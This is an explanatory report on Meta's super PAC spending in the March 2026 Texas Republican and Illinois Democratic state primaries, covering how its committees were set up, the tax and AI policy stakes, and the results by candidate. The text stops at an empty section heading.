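# Meta's super PAC spending in the 2026 Texas and Illinois state races

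## How Meta set up its state election committees, August 2025 to February 2026

In February 2026 Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began paying for political ads in state elections, starting with Texas and Illinois. It backed Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois ahead of the March primaries, in which each party's voters choose nominees for the November general election. One Meta-funded committee spent more than $1.2 million on the Texas primaries, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The largest share went to Kelly Hancock, a candidate for comptroller (the state's chief financial officer), according to Brandon Waltens, senior editor of the conservative outlet Texas Scorecard. A second committee spent about $750,000 on four legislative races in Illinois, and its candidate won in one of them, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*.

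Those sums are small compared with the $65 million that Meta planned to spend on the year's elections, according to a New York Times report on February 18, 2026. Meta had never spent that much on an election. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), in the Daily Beast, reported that the company had assembled the money over the previous half-year and took back $25 million in the summer of 2026.

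### Why a company may spend on elections at all

American law treats gifts to candidates differently from advertisements about them. Corporations may not give money to federal candidates, as Meta states on its political engagement page. States set their own rules for state offices, and Meta gives directly to state candidates where those rules allow it.

Advertising, however, counts as an independent expenditure if the advertiser does not coordinate with any candidate's campaign, and corporations have been free to spend as much as they like on independent expenditures since the Supreme Court's decision in Citizens United v. FEC (2010). In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that wants tighter rules, describes corporations and very rich individuals as a major and growing source of election money since that decision.

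This kind of spending usually goes through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Permitted donors include corporations, associations and individuals, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The term comes from federal elections, where super PACs register with the Federal Election Commission. Meta's committees work on state races and are outside that system, so "super PAC" describes their activities more accurately than their legal status.

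Legally, the committees are Section 527 organizations, tax-exempt political groups named after a section of the tax code. Such groups report their donors and spending to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) or to state regulators. According to ProPublica's *527 Explorer*, a searchable database of their IRS filings, a group's primary purpose must be to influence who wins public office for it to qualify for the exemption. Donors get no tax deduction, but the FEC's restrictions on who may give and how much don't apply to them. A group that works only on state and local offices and already files public reports with a state can skip the periodic IRS report of donors and spending, but Meta's two party committees still filed it.

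Meta chose to spend on state elections, and gave reasons for doing so, although Citizens United would equally have let it pay for advertising about candidates for Congress.

### From a small PAC to $65 million

Until 2025 Meta's spending on elections was modest for a company of its size. It spent mainly through a conventional political action committee, which it founded in 2011 as Facebook, Inc. PAC. The company says the committee exists because many employees want to support federal candidates. contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*, a tally of money going to Congress, lists $663,200 in gifts from the committee to 148 sitting members from 2021 to 2026. A typical member got between $2,000 and $7,000, and the split between the parties was close to even. The tally leaves out losing candidates and former members, so the true total is higher, but $65 million is still on the order of a hundred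 times as much.

Anastasakos reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund in 2024, but the Wall Street Journal story she links to identifies Meta as the donor. An inaugural fund pays for ceremonies held after the election, so the gift could earn goodwill but could not help anyone get elected.

In August 2025, Meta launched a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell META. The company put $20 million into it that year. On September 23, Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP), an umbrella committee for the rest of the country. Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland said only that the investment was in the "tens of millions", according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025), which first reported the launch. The figure turned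 out to be $45 million. That puts ATEP tenth among all the Section 527 organizations in ProPublica's database by money received over two years, level with the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, the Democratic Party's arm for state legislative races.

Two more committees followed. Forge the Future Project backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow backs Democrats. ProPublica's database entries for them, *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*, show reporting periods beginning on November 20 and November 18, 2025, respectively. So the committees had existed for about three months when the Times described them in February, though they received no money before the new year.

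| Committee | Territory | First step | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| META California | California state races | August 2025 | $20 million in 2025 |
| ATEP | State races elsewhere, both parties | September 2025 | $45 million |
| Forge the Future Project | Republicans, first in Texas | November 2025 | $2.75 million by March 31, 2026 |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Democrats, first in Illinois | November 2025 | $2.75 million by March 31, 2026 |

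The party committees started with equal funding, but by the end of March Forge the Future Project had spent $1.36 million and Making Our Tomorrow $694,332, about half as much. Making Our Tomorrow's total is somewhat below the $750,000 in IPM Newsroom's account of the Illinois races, a figure that matches what Meta gave the committee in that state. Together the two committees had spent about 3% of the $65 million.

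### Who ran them, and for what

Meta hired Brian Baker, a longtime Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, to run ATEP together, with Baker handling the Republican side and Hilltop the Democratic side. The senior figure inside the company was Brian Rice, its vice president of public policy. Rice is also the chair of Making Our Tomorrow, and Nhi Pham of San Francisco is its treasurer, according to the Illinois registration data on Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow* page. Khaki Brownlow is the treasurer of Forge the Future Project. Meta's Head of Global Policy oversees the company's political activity, and a committee of independent board members oversees its policy on contributions.

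The IRS entries for the two party committees describe their purpose only in general terms, using the same sentence: "Support or oppose the election of state and local candidates." The Illinois registration is even vaguer, giving the aim as supporting candidates and communities.

Meta gave more detail about its aims when it launched ATEP. Holland said the committee would promote and defend American technology companies, advocate for progress in AI, and put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. She presented it as a defense against badly drafted state bills, counting 1,100 of them in 2025 alone, and argued that they could hurt the United States in its competition with China. Rice complained of a "patchwork", the industry's word for AI laws that differ from state to state.

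The timing supports that account, at least in part. Earlier in 2025, Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but failed to pass it, so new rules were most likely to come from the states. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that influence over AI policy had moved from Washington to state legislatures. Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, was a little surprised that the companies were pushing back so hard, since he did not find the proposed rules stringent. He thought the companies were preparing for larger demands later. The two views are compatible, and under both, the spending is meant to influence who will be in office when the next bills come up.

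The parental clause fits Meta's wider policy positions, though it looks out of place among the other clauses. Meta wants laws that would require app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Apple and Google run the largest app stores, so such a law would put much of the work on them and less on Meta. Many parents might welcome it, but Meta also has an interest in placing the legal duty on app stores.

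Rice said Meta would support state candidates who "embrace AI development" and champion the American technology industry, and the company added that party would not matter. Many of the candidates its committees later helped already held office. Waltens describes the Texas House candidates on the Republican list as incumbents, and one of the four Illinois candidates, Jamie Andrade, who lost, was a sitting representative.

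Meta says on its political engagement page that it makes no campaign contribution in the expectation of getting something in return, and that it supports state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities". These statements are consistent if the company picks candidates who already agree with it, which is also the lawful approach.

### From Meta to the mailbox

According to Illinois records, Making Our Tomorrow registered with the state on February 11, 2026. The next day Meta Platforms gave it $750,000 in a single contribution. On February 18, the day of the Times report, the committee made the first of 39 payments, all to one firm, Progressive Campaign Solutions LLC. By March 9 the payments totaled $561,032, an average of about $14,400 each. Illinois voted on March 17, less than five weeks after the committee registered.

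The arrangement in Texas was the same. Meta gave the Republican committee $1.365 million in February, Waltens reports, and nearly all of the committee's spending went through FP1 Strategies, a Virginia consulting firm that handled digital advertising, mail and phone calls to primary voters. None of the money went to the candidates, and the spending counted as independent, and therefore had no cap, as long as nobody coordinated it with their campaigns.

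Meta had given ATEP $45 million for races outside California, but the records in both states list Meta itself as the donor, not ATEP. ATEP's $45 million and META California's $20 million already add up to $65 million, so the direct gifts appear to be on top of the announced budget. Alternatively, the committees may have listed Meta as the original source of money that passed through ATEP. The sums are too small to change the overall picture, but they are a reason to treat $65 million as an approximate figure for the program rather than an audited total.

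Meta's Texas committee registered as "Forge the Future Project with Meta", so its full name told voters who was paying. The Illinois committee's name, "Making Our Tomorrow", didn't mention Meta, and a voter would have had to look up its donors in the state's records. Other AI groups were even harder to identify. The Texas Tribune found that they used names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and ran advertisements that seldom mentioned AI.

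Meta was the only donor in the Illinois data and gave under its own corporate name, so this was far from "dark money", the term for election spending whose sources stay secret. Campaign Legal Center (2026) endorsed an Illinois bill in April, H.B. 5154, that would make groups disclose the original sources of the money behind large independent expenditures. The bill would have added little for Making Our Tomorrow, because its money came directly from Meta. It would matter much more for a committee funded through an intermediary.

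Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, told ProPublica that reporters, opponents and investigators find things more readily in FEC filings because these are easier to search than the reports of Section 527 organizations. Meta also lists its committees on its own page, but it was slow to complete the list. An earlier version named only META California and ATEP. The later version, which links to the company's lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026, names all four committees.

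### State offices, not Congress

Meta's committees were set up to influence state and local races. Axios described ATEP from the start as a nonfederal committee for electing state candidates, and the purpose stated in the two party committees' IRS filings covers only state and local office. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, was therefore wrong when it wrote, in an early summary of the Times report, that the two party committees would work to influence "congressional races" in Illinois and Texas. In Texas, the money went to races for comptroller and the legislature. In Illinois, the day before the primary, Capitol Fax's *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (2026), a report by a newsletter on Illinois politics, counted Meta's $561,000 among the spending on state contests.

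Meta's state spending is easy to confuse with other AI money that went to congressional candidates in the same two states in the same weeks. In Texas, AI-linked super PACs spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven candidates for Congress. More than three quarters of it came from American Mission, part of Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation and whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The rest came from two groups on the other side of the regulation debate, allies of a nonprofit that the AI company Anthropic had given $20 million. In Illinois, another arm of Leading the Future, Think Big, spent $2.5 million on two candidates for the US House. Adding those sums to Meta's, or crediting Meta with those candidates, mixes up separate donors with separate aims.

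## What Meta had at stake in Texas and Illinois in early 2026

When Meta's Texas committee began advertising in February 2026, the company was running two data centers in the state and building a third. Meta's data centers are warehouses of computer servers that run Facebook, Instagram and, increasingly, its AI models. The company had put its total investment in Texas at $10 billion the previous October, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Meta to spend $1.5 billion on AI data center in Texas* (2025). Its physical presence in Illinois was smaller, but the governor there was about to propose a fee on social media companies, and legislators were considering several AI bills.

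Some of the threats that people later cited as Meta's reason for spending became public only after the company had funded its committees.

### Three data centers in Texas

| Site | Status in February 2026 | Investment | Local tax terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth | Open since 2017 | $1 billion, projected in 2015 | $146.7 million in property tax abatements |
| Temple | Two buildings running, a third under construction | $800 million announced in 2022; about $5.8 billion by an outside estimate | 75% off city property tax for ten years, then further grants for ten more |
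| El Paso | Under construction, due to open in 2028 | $1.5 billion announced | 80% off city and county property tax, worth up to $550 million |

The Fort Worth figures come from Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry*, part of a database of public subsidies to companies. Facebook, as Meta was then called, projected 100 jobs in Fort Worth, so the local tax relief came to nearly $1.5 million per projected job.

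The Temple data center was to have about 900,000 square feet on 393 acres and about 100 permanent jobs, according to the City of Temple's *Meta to build new Hyperscale Data Center in Temple*. Even after the tax break, the city manager expected just under $7 million a year in property taxes, The Dallas Express reported. In 2023, Meta demolished the half-built data center and started again with one designed for AI, according to *Meta Temple*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images and company disclosures. Epoch AI estimates that two buildings were running by December 2025 and had cost $5.8 billion, about seven times the announced figure. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists a construction cost of $880 million for one building, so most of the $5.8 billion probably went to chips and other equipment.

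Some Temple residents object to the terms. Sarah Royer, who founded a residents' group, told the city council that the city's largest taxpayers were paying "a fraction of their share" while residents serviced $118 million of infrastructure debt, KXXV reported.

El Paso is the largest of the three projects. The site covers about 1,000 acres and can grow to 1 gigawatt of power, according to Reuters' *Meta commits $1.5 billion for AI data center in Texas* (2025). Meta committed $800 million in December 2023 and raised that to $1.5 billion in October 2025. It raised the figure again, to more than $10 billion, on March 26, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026) reported. By then the Texas primary was over, so $1.5 billion was the public figure while Meta's ads were running. (The $10 billion that Meta cited in October was its total for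 the whole state.)

The City of El Paso's *Data Centers* page values the city and county tax relief at about $110 million for the first of five phases and up to $550 million for all five. To receive it, Meta must maintain an $800 million investment and 50 jobs. Mendoza-Moyers (2025) reported in *Meta to build $1.5 billion data center in Northeast El Paso* that other local bodies, including the schools and the public hospital, still collect their full property tax, and that the site would become El Paso Electric's largest retail customer. The site's water contract permits an average of 1.5 million gallons a day once it is fully built, more than the local oil refinery used in 2024, though Meta expects to use far less.

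Meta negotiated these property tax deals with cities and counties, and state officials have little say over them. But the Legislature can change the state's own tax break for data centers.

### The sales tax exemption and the comptroller

Texas charges a state sales tax of 6.25%. Since 2013 it has exempted the servers, software, cooling systems, generators and electricity that qualifying data centers buy. In 2015 the Texas Legislature added a longer exemption for bigger projects in *H.B. No. 2712*, and Meta's sites use that one.

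The Texas Comptroller's *State Sales Tax Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers* describes the procedure. A company applies to the comptroller with plans for a site of at least 250,000 square feet. It commits to invest $500 million and create 40 jobs within five years, with the jobs paying at least 120% of the county's average wage. It must also reserve 20 megawatts of transmission capacity. If the project meets the conditions, the comptroller certifies it and issues registration numbers. The company gives these to its suppliers, who then charge no state sales tax for the next 20 years. A smaller data center, with at least 100,000 square feet, $200 million and 20 jobs, gets the exemption for 10 or 15 years.

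The tax savings begin immediately, but the company has five years to meet its investment and job commitments. At the fifth anniversary, the comptroller audits both. If the company has fallen short, the comptroller ends its certification, and the company owes the tax on everything it bought, plus penalties and interest. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by July 2026 the comptroller's office had audited 20 of 138 certified data centers and found six in breach.

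Meta's sites appear on the state's list, the Texas Comptroller's *Data Centers in Texas*, under other names:

- Winner LLC has held an exemption since June 2015, and it runs until June 2035. Good Jobs First identifies the company as a Meta subsidiary, and the date fits Fort Worth, Meta's only Texas data center at the time.
- Polmer LLC has held one since February 2022. A building filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists Polmer as owner at the address of Meta's Temple site.
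- Wurldwide LLC, the Meta subsidiary in El Paso, received its exemption in September 2025.
- Polmer is also the occupant of a second Temple data center, which belongs to the developer Rowan. That registration dates from January 21, 2026, about three weeks before Meta's Illinois committee registered with that state.

So Meta's stake in the exemption goes beyond its own three campuses. The comptroller's office refused to release Meta's savings by facility, citing a state law that protects competitive business information, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Good Jobs First guesses that the saving for El Paso is $125 million. It took 6.25% of the $400 million that Meta was expected to spend on equipment in one phase and multiplied by five, but says it had no data on the actual tax relief. At the same rate, Meta would have saved about $360 million in Temple if it had spent the entire $5.8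 billion on exempt purchases. The actual saving is lower because some of the money went on land and buildings.

Even with that much uncertainty, the exemption is worth far more than Meta spent on the election. The $1.365 million Meta gave its Texas committee equals the state sales tax on about $22 million of equipment.

The comptroller's office decides whether an applicant meets the exemption's conditions, checks up on it later, and estimates what the exemption costs the state, but the comptroller can't repeal the exemption or change its rate. Legislators take the cost estimates seriously, particularly when they rise as fast as these did. The exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year until 2022 and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. In 2025 the office forecast a cost of $3.2 billion over two years, up from an earlier projection of about $180 million.

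Kelly Hancock, whom Meta's committee backed, was already acting comptroller when the second Temple registration took effect. Statute sets the criteria, so the timing is not evidence of a favor, but Meta did spend money to help elect an official whose staff handled its applications. The next comptroller would also oversee an audit of Meta almost immediately, since the 2022 Temple registration reaches its fifth anniversary in February 2027. The 2023 demolition left Meta only about 14 months of operation in which to fill the 40 required jobs, but it will probably pass because it had announced about 100.

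### Hood County and the next Legislature

Opposition to data centers was growing among Texas Republicans just as Meta's money arrived. On February 7 the state party's executive committee unanimously adopted a resolution on new data centers. Much of its language reappears in the Hood County Commissioners' Court's *Resolution on the Establishment of Additional Data Centers* (2026), which called for a special session of the Legislature. (A commissioners' court is a Texas county's governing board.)

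Hood County, about 40 miles southwest of Fort Worth, had at least four data centers on the way. On February 10 its commissioners considered a six-month pause on new ones to study their effects on water, power and air quality. Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney disclosed a letter to Attorney General Ken Paxton from Paul Bettencourt, the Republican who chairs the state Senate's local government committee, The Texas Tribune reported. Bettencourt argued that a county has only the powers that the constitution or a statute expressly gives it, and that no law lets a county impose a moratorium. He and Representative Jared Patterson, who also signed the letter, asked Paxton to investigate such counties and "explore any necessary legal actions", according to Texas Scorecard.

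The commissioners rejected the pause 3 to 2. Dave Eagle, one of the two in favor, called the message "a threat letter". On February 24 they rejected a moratorium again by the same margin and asked Paxton for a formal opinion on their powers, according to KERA's *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium, seeks attorney general's opinion* (2026). Hood County's position was stronger than most because a 1999 law gives it alone some extra authority over development to protect nearby lakes and rivers. Even so, the county's lawyers advised that this authority did not allow a moratorium.

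Meta had little directly at stake in the vote. The best known of the Hood County projects, the 2,600-acre Comanche Circle, belongs to the developer Sailfish, and Meta's three campuses are in cities that had invited them. But a ruling that counties could stop construction would have limited where the whole industry could build. The dispute also showed that Republicans were divided over data centers, which gave an industry donor a reason to care who won Republican primaries.

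Texas had already regulated AI itself in 2025, when it passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Lee (2026), in *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers*, describes it as a comprehensive law that forbids AI for child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, as well as AI that violates constitutional rights, discriminates or encourages self-harm. The law does not cover data centers.

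The Texas Legislature holds its regular sessions in odd-numbered years, so there was no new AI bill for Meta to fight in February 2026. The next session would open in January 2027, and the 2026 elections were Meta's chance to influence which legislators would be voting in it.

The leaders of both chambers, House Speaker Dustin Burrows and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, put data centers among their priorities for the 2027 session, according to The Texas Tribune. Phil King, a Republican state senator, said at a spring hearing that people were asking legislators about data centers everywhere they went. Patrick wanted the centers to supply their own power so that they wouldn't raise other customers' bills.

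Public talk of ending the tax exemption came later. Joan Huffman, who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, said in April that she might file a bill to repeal it. By July, Warner and Thornton (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, expected the exemption to be a major target in 2027, even for projects that already had it. Meta could have anticipated this, because the comptroller's forecast of more than $3 billion dates from 2025. But nobody has produced a document from before the primary in which Meta says it was worried about the exemption.

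### Illinois: a fee, a pause and three AI bills

Meta's largest known commitment in Illinois was a June 2025 agreement to buy the output of the Clinton nuclear plant, about 1.1 gigawatts, for 20 years starting in June 2027. The plant's owner, Constellation, keeps feeding the power into the regional grid, so the contract supports Meta's clean energy claims but doesn't supply any one data center. Meta also has a data center in DeKalb, west of Chicago.

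In his annual budget address on February 18, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, made two proposals that directly concerned Meta. The New York Times reported on Meta's election plans the same day.

Pritzker proposed a monthly fee on social media companies, which he expected to raise about $200 million a year for education. The fee would rise in tiers with the number of active Illinois users whose data a company collects, and companies could not pass it on to users. Bloomberg Law's *Pritzker Pitches Social-Media Fee in Illinois Budget Plan* (2026) named Facebook and Instagram among the platforms the fee could cover. Meta's share would depend on the tiers, but even a tenth of the total would be $20 million a year, about 27 times what Meta gave its Illinois committee.

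The other was a two-year halt to state tax incentives for new data centers, starting July 1. Illinois had at least 222 data centers, the fifth-highest number of any state, according to Axios' *Illinois freezes data center tax incentives amid energy concerns* (2026). The governor's main reason was the price of electricity, according to Insurance Journal's *Pritzker to Halt Data Center Tax Perks as Power Bills Soar* (2026), and he also wanted the region's grid operator to make large users pay their fair share. NRDC's *Pritzker Announces Two Year Suspension of State Tax Incentives* said the halt would apply to new developments, so it would make Meta's next Illinois data center more expensive but would not affect the existing one in DeKalb. NRDC, an environmental group, also supported the POWER Act, a bill from earlier in February that would put further conditions on data centers to keep utility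 bills down and protect water.

Pritzker's spring agenda also included more privacy protection for children on social media and limits on the algorithms that choose what minors see. Because Meta earns its money from the attention its feeds attract, the limits on algorithms could cost it more than the fee, though nobody has estimated how much.

Legislators had a separate set of AI bills. Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground*, a report from a publication that covers AI policy, describes the three main ones:

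- **HB 4705**, from Representative Daniel Didech, resembles the laws that California and New York passed in 2025 on the safety practices of the largest AI developers. It adds rules for children: a developer would have to publish a child safety plan, have outsiders audit it, and provide a way to report risks to children.
- **SB 3502**, from Senator Rachel Ventura, would let people bring class actions against AI developers. Ventura says she wants the fear of lawsuits to make companies test more before they release a product.
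- **SB 3444**, from Senator Bill Cunningham, goes the other way. It would shield developers of the most advanced AI from liability if they had followed a set of light safety procedures.

Meta has reason to take Illinois class actions seriously, since Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle one over its use of facial recognition. But Transformer found that no industry representative had testified or commented publicly on Didech's or Ventura's bills, so any account of Meta's view of them is a guess. An AI developer might well want Cunningham's bill to pass, since it closely follows an idea from OpenAI's head of global affairs.

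### A patchwork, or no rules at all

Meta said it was spending on state races because of the "patchwork" of AI laws. A company that offers the same AI model everywhere would have to comply with as many as fifty sets of rules. It could build the model to meet the strictest rules, which would let one state decide for the rest, or it could maintain different versions for different states. People who make this argument usually want one national standard in place of state laws.

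Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has passed no such standard and that states can act faster and fit the rules to their own needs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, doubts that the companies are after uniform rules. He told Lee he thought they wanted to oppose "any regulation, any limitation", because a rule is hard to reverse once passed.

Spending on state candidates fits both accounts, because if friendly legislators pass fewer AI laws, the result is a smaller patchwork and less regulation. Meta's response to a bill that copies another state's rules would help distinguish the two. HB 4705 takes much of its content from California and New York, so a company worried only about fifty different laws should mind it less than a bill with new rules. Meta could fairly object to the child safety provisions, which are new, but opposition to the parts that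 match the other states' laws would be good evidence for Steinhauser's view. Meta has no known public position on the bill.

The patchwork argument also covers only some of what Meta had at stake:

| Measure | Subject | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas sales tax exemption | Tax | In force |
| Hood County moratorium | Land use and water | Rejected twice |
| Texas AI law | AI | Passed in 2025 |
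| Illinois social media fee | Social media and tax | Proposed on February 18 |
| Illinois halt to data center incentives | Tax and electricity | Proposed on February 18 |
| Illinois limits on algorithms for minors | Social media | Part of the governor's agenda |
| HB 4705 and SB 3502 | AI | Bills that would add duties or liability |
| SB 3444 | AI | Bill that would reduce liability |

AI depends on data centers, but a sales tax on servers is not an AI rule. Texas's list of exempt companies includes bitcoin miners and the insurer State Farm. The Illinois fee would apply to a platform whether or not it used AI. Recommendation algorithms are technically a form of AI, but the proposal was about what children see on social media, which is closer to Meta's other announced aim, parental control over children's apps.

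Meta has described its motives only in general terms. Brian Rice's pledge to support candidates who champion the American technology industry could cover tax breaks, but it doesn't mention them. Tax agreements, state registrations and budget proposals document Meta's financial interests. The idea that those interests motivated the election spending is an inference, and the evidence for it differs between the two states.

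For Illinois, advocates told Transformer that Meta was seeking legislators' votes on the governor's plans, such as the halt to incentives and the social media measures. They inferred this because the candidates Meta backed had no particular record on AI. The dates weaken this explanation. Meta funded its committee six days before the budget address, and only one of its four candidates was a sitting legislator. The other three could not have voted before January 2027. The advocates could still be right, since Meta may have heard about the proposals early and a two-year halt would still be in force when the new members arrived. It is also possible that Meta started with Texas and Illinois because both hold their primaries in March, earlier than most states.

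The evidence for a tax motive is stronger in Texas. The largest share of Meta's money went to the race for comptroller, an office that doesn't write or enforce AI rules but administers a tax exemption Meta uses at all its Texas sites. A wish to avoid a patchwork of AI laws cannot explain that choice, but a wish to protect the exemption or to gain goodwill among the state's Republican leaders could.

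## The Texas Republican primary, February and March 2026

Forge the Future Project, Meta's Republican committee, began advertising in Texas on February 20, 2026, three days after early voting opened for the March 3 primary. It supported twelve candidates and spent the most on Kelly Hancock, the acting comptroller, who lost by more than 30 points. Ten of the eleven legislative candidates it backed won their nominations, and the other, Brett Ligon, still faced a special election in May, as Lee reported.

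The amounts below are rounded from those that Waltens reported from the committee's campaign finance filings.

| Candidate | Office and district | Status | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller, statewide | Open seat (Hancock held it by appointment) | $495,000 | Lost with 23.7% |
| Trent Ashby | Senate 3 | Open seat | $194,000 | Won with 62% |
| David Cook | Senate 22 | Open seat | $174,000 | Won |
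| Brett Ligon | Senate 4 | Vacant seat | $152,000 | Special election in May |
| Cole Hefner | House 5 | Incumbent | $38,000 | Won |
| Cody Harris | House 8 | Incumbent | $38,000 | Won |
| Morgan Meyer | House 108 | Incumbent | $29,000 | Won |
| Helen Kerwin | House 58 | Incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Won |
| Pat Curry | House 56 | Incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Won |
| Caroline Harris Davila | House 52 | Incumbent | $23,000 | Won |
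| Lacey Hull | House 138 | Incumbent | $21,000 | Won |
| Janie Lopez | House 37 | Incumbent | Just under $9,000 | Won |

The twelve amounts total about $1.23 million. Hancock got 40%, the three Senate candidates 42% and the eight House members 17%. So more than four fifths of the money went to races without an elected incumbent, although two thirds of the candidates were House members defending their seats. American Mission, the AI industry group that backed Republicans for Congress in Texas, also concentrated on open seats, according to The Texas Tribune.

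Hancock tops the table partly because his electorate was so large. About 2.07 million people voted in the Republican primary for comptroller, so the committee spent roughly 24 cents per voter on him. In Ashby's race it spent $1.68 per voter, seven times as much. District size also explains most of the gap between the Senate and House candidates. Texas has 31 senators and 150 representatives, so a Senate district has almost five times as many people as a House district, and the committee spent a little over six times as much on the average Senate candidate. The dollar amounts are therefore a poor guide to how much Meta wanted each candidate to win, though the size of the electorate doesn't explain why Meta chose to enter the statewide race and support Hancock.

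### How the reported totals fit together

Press reports put the committee's Texas spending at $1.2 million or $1.3 million, and Meta's February contribution at $1.365 million. These figures are compatible. The amounts for the twelve candidates add up to about $1.23 million, which matches the "more than $1.2 million" that Waltens and the Tribune reported. Lee's $1.3 million is probably the same total rounded up, or it may include costs the committee did not assign to any candidate. Meta's contribution was about $135,000 more than the candidate total.

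The committee reported to the IRS that it had spent $1.36 million by March 31, according to ProPublica. That is almost exactly what Meta gave it in February, so the committee seems to have spent the difference too. Some of that money may have paid for advertising in the last days before the vote, since the state records available in early April stopped at the end of February, as Lee pointed out. If all of it did, the amounts in the table are about a tenth too low. The other likely use is overhead.

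The committee received $2.75 million that quarter, about half of it in February and the other $1.385 million in January or March. It ended March with about $1.385 million unspent, so the Texas primary used roughly half of Meta's money and left the rest for later races.

*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned online tracker based on Texas Ethics Commission filings, offers a rough check. It put Meta's combined election spending in Texas and Illinois at $1.9 million through June 22. Subtracting the roughly $694,000 that the Illinois committee spent leaves about $1.2 million for Texas. The tracker lists Meta's large February gift under February 23, three days after the ads began. Because the tracker logs filings, this is more likely the date the committee reported the gift than the date it received it.

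### Ads about taxes and schools

The first ads were digital and supported Hancock, Ashby and Ligon, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026). The Hancock ad praised his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education but did not mention AI or data centers. FP1 Strategies, the committee's consulting firm, later added mail and phone calls.

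Kelly Hancock's own message was similar. His campaign website led with border security, school choice, cutting red tape and his suspension of a contracting program for businesses owned by women and minorities. The home page did not mention AI or data centers either. A group that makes independent expenditures can copy a candidate's public themes without coordinating with the campaign, so the resemblance does not suggest anything improper.

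AI groups had a practical reason to avoid mentioning AI, since the Tribune cited polls in which most voters were skeptical of it and did not want data centers in their communities. American Mission only hinted at the subject. Its television ad for Jessica Steinmann, a candidate for Congress, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable. The Hancock ad, as the Chronicle described it, did not even hint at AI, and only the words "With Meta" in the committee's name indicated that a technology company had an interest in the race.

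The primary was therefore not a vote on AI, at least as far as Meta's advertising was concerned. Neither Hancock's defeat nor the ten victories are evidence of whether Republicans accepted or rejected Meta's views on AI.

### The comptroller race

The comptroller collects taxes, pays the state's bills and estimates how much money legislators will have to spend. The seat had last been open in 2014. In March 2025, Comptroller Glenn Hegar was about to leave to run the Texas A&M University System, and two Republicans quickly entered the race for his job.

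Don Huffines, a wealthy Dallas businessman and former state senator, had run against Governor Greg Abbott in the 2022 primary and attacked him as too moderate. Christi Craddick sat on the Railroad Commission, which despite its name regulates oil and gas. Michael Berlanga, an accountant, also ran but was never a serious contender.

Abbott wanted Hancock, then a state senator from North Richland Hills, near Fort Worth, but Texas law does not let a governor appoint a sitting legislator to such a post. Hancock resigned from the Senate in June 2025 to become Hegar's chief clerk, and became acting comptroller when Hegar left on July 1. Wallace (2025), in *This low-key agency is generating one of Texas’ hottest GOP primary fights*, explained that Abbott had his own reason to care about the office, because the comptroller would run his new $1 billion private school voucher program, which was among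 his biggest political achievements.

The three leading candidates ran similar campaigns, The Texas Tribune reported. All three promised to investigate fraud and cut waste, and took conservative positions on immigration, diversity programs and transgender athletes. Huffines talked about "DOGE-ing" the state government, after Elon Musk's cost-cutting drive in Washington, and said he would refuse a salary. Craddick promised to audit state spending and look harder at local governments. The comptroller could not have done all of this, because the Legislature had taken away the office's audit authority over the years.

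None of these themes had much to do with Meta. Sarah Eckhardt, a state senator from Austin who won the Democratic nomination, came closest when she complained about tax dollars wasted on "corporate tax breaks", but she did not single out data centers.

The candidates differed little on policy, and the state's best-known Republicans disagreed about whom to support. Abbott backed Hancock, as did business groups such as the Texas Trucking Association. Senator Ted Cruz endorsed Huffines, as had the activist Charlie Kirk before Kirk's death, and Donald Trump endorsed him late in the campaign. Meta was therefore opposing the president's candidate in a Republican primary, a little over a year after it gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The company may not have expected this when it committed its money to the race.

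Going into the last week of the comptroller race, Huffines, Craddick and Hancock had reported spending $16 million between them. Hegar had spent $1.2 million by the same point in 2022, when he beat a Republican challenger. The Texas Tribune (2026) listed comptroller among the offices where candidates set spending records, in the most expensive March primary the state had ever held. Over one two-week period late in the campaign, Hancock spent $2.6 million, roughly two thirds of it from Abbott. Meta's $495,000 was in addition to that. It was a large sum for a corporation to spend on a comptroller race, but less than a third of what Abbott contributed over those two weeks.

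Branch Politics' *Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts, Republican Primary* gives the result:

| Candidate | Share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Don Huffines | 57.4% |
| Kelly Hancock | 23.7% |
| Christi Craddick | 15.1% |
| Michael Berlanga | 3.9% |

A Texas primary goes to a runoff if nobody wins a majority. Huffines easily avoided one in a field of four, winning almost 700,000 more votes than Hancock.

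### Why Hancock lost

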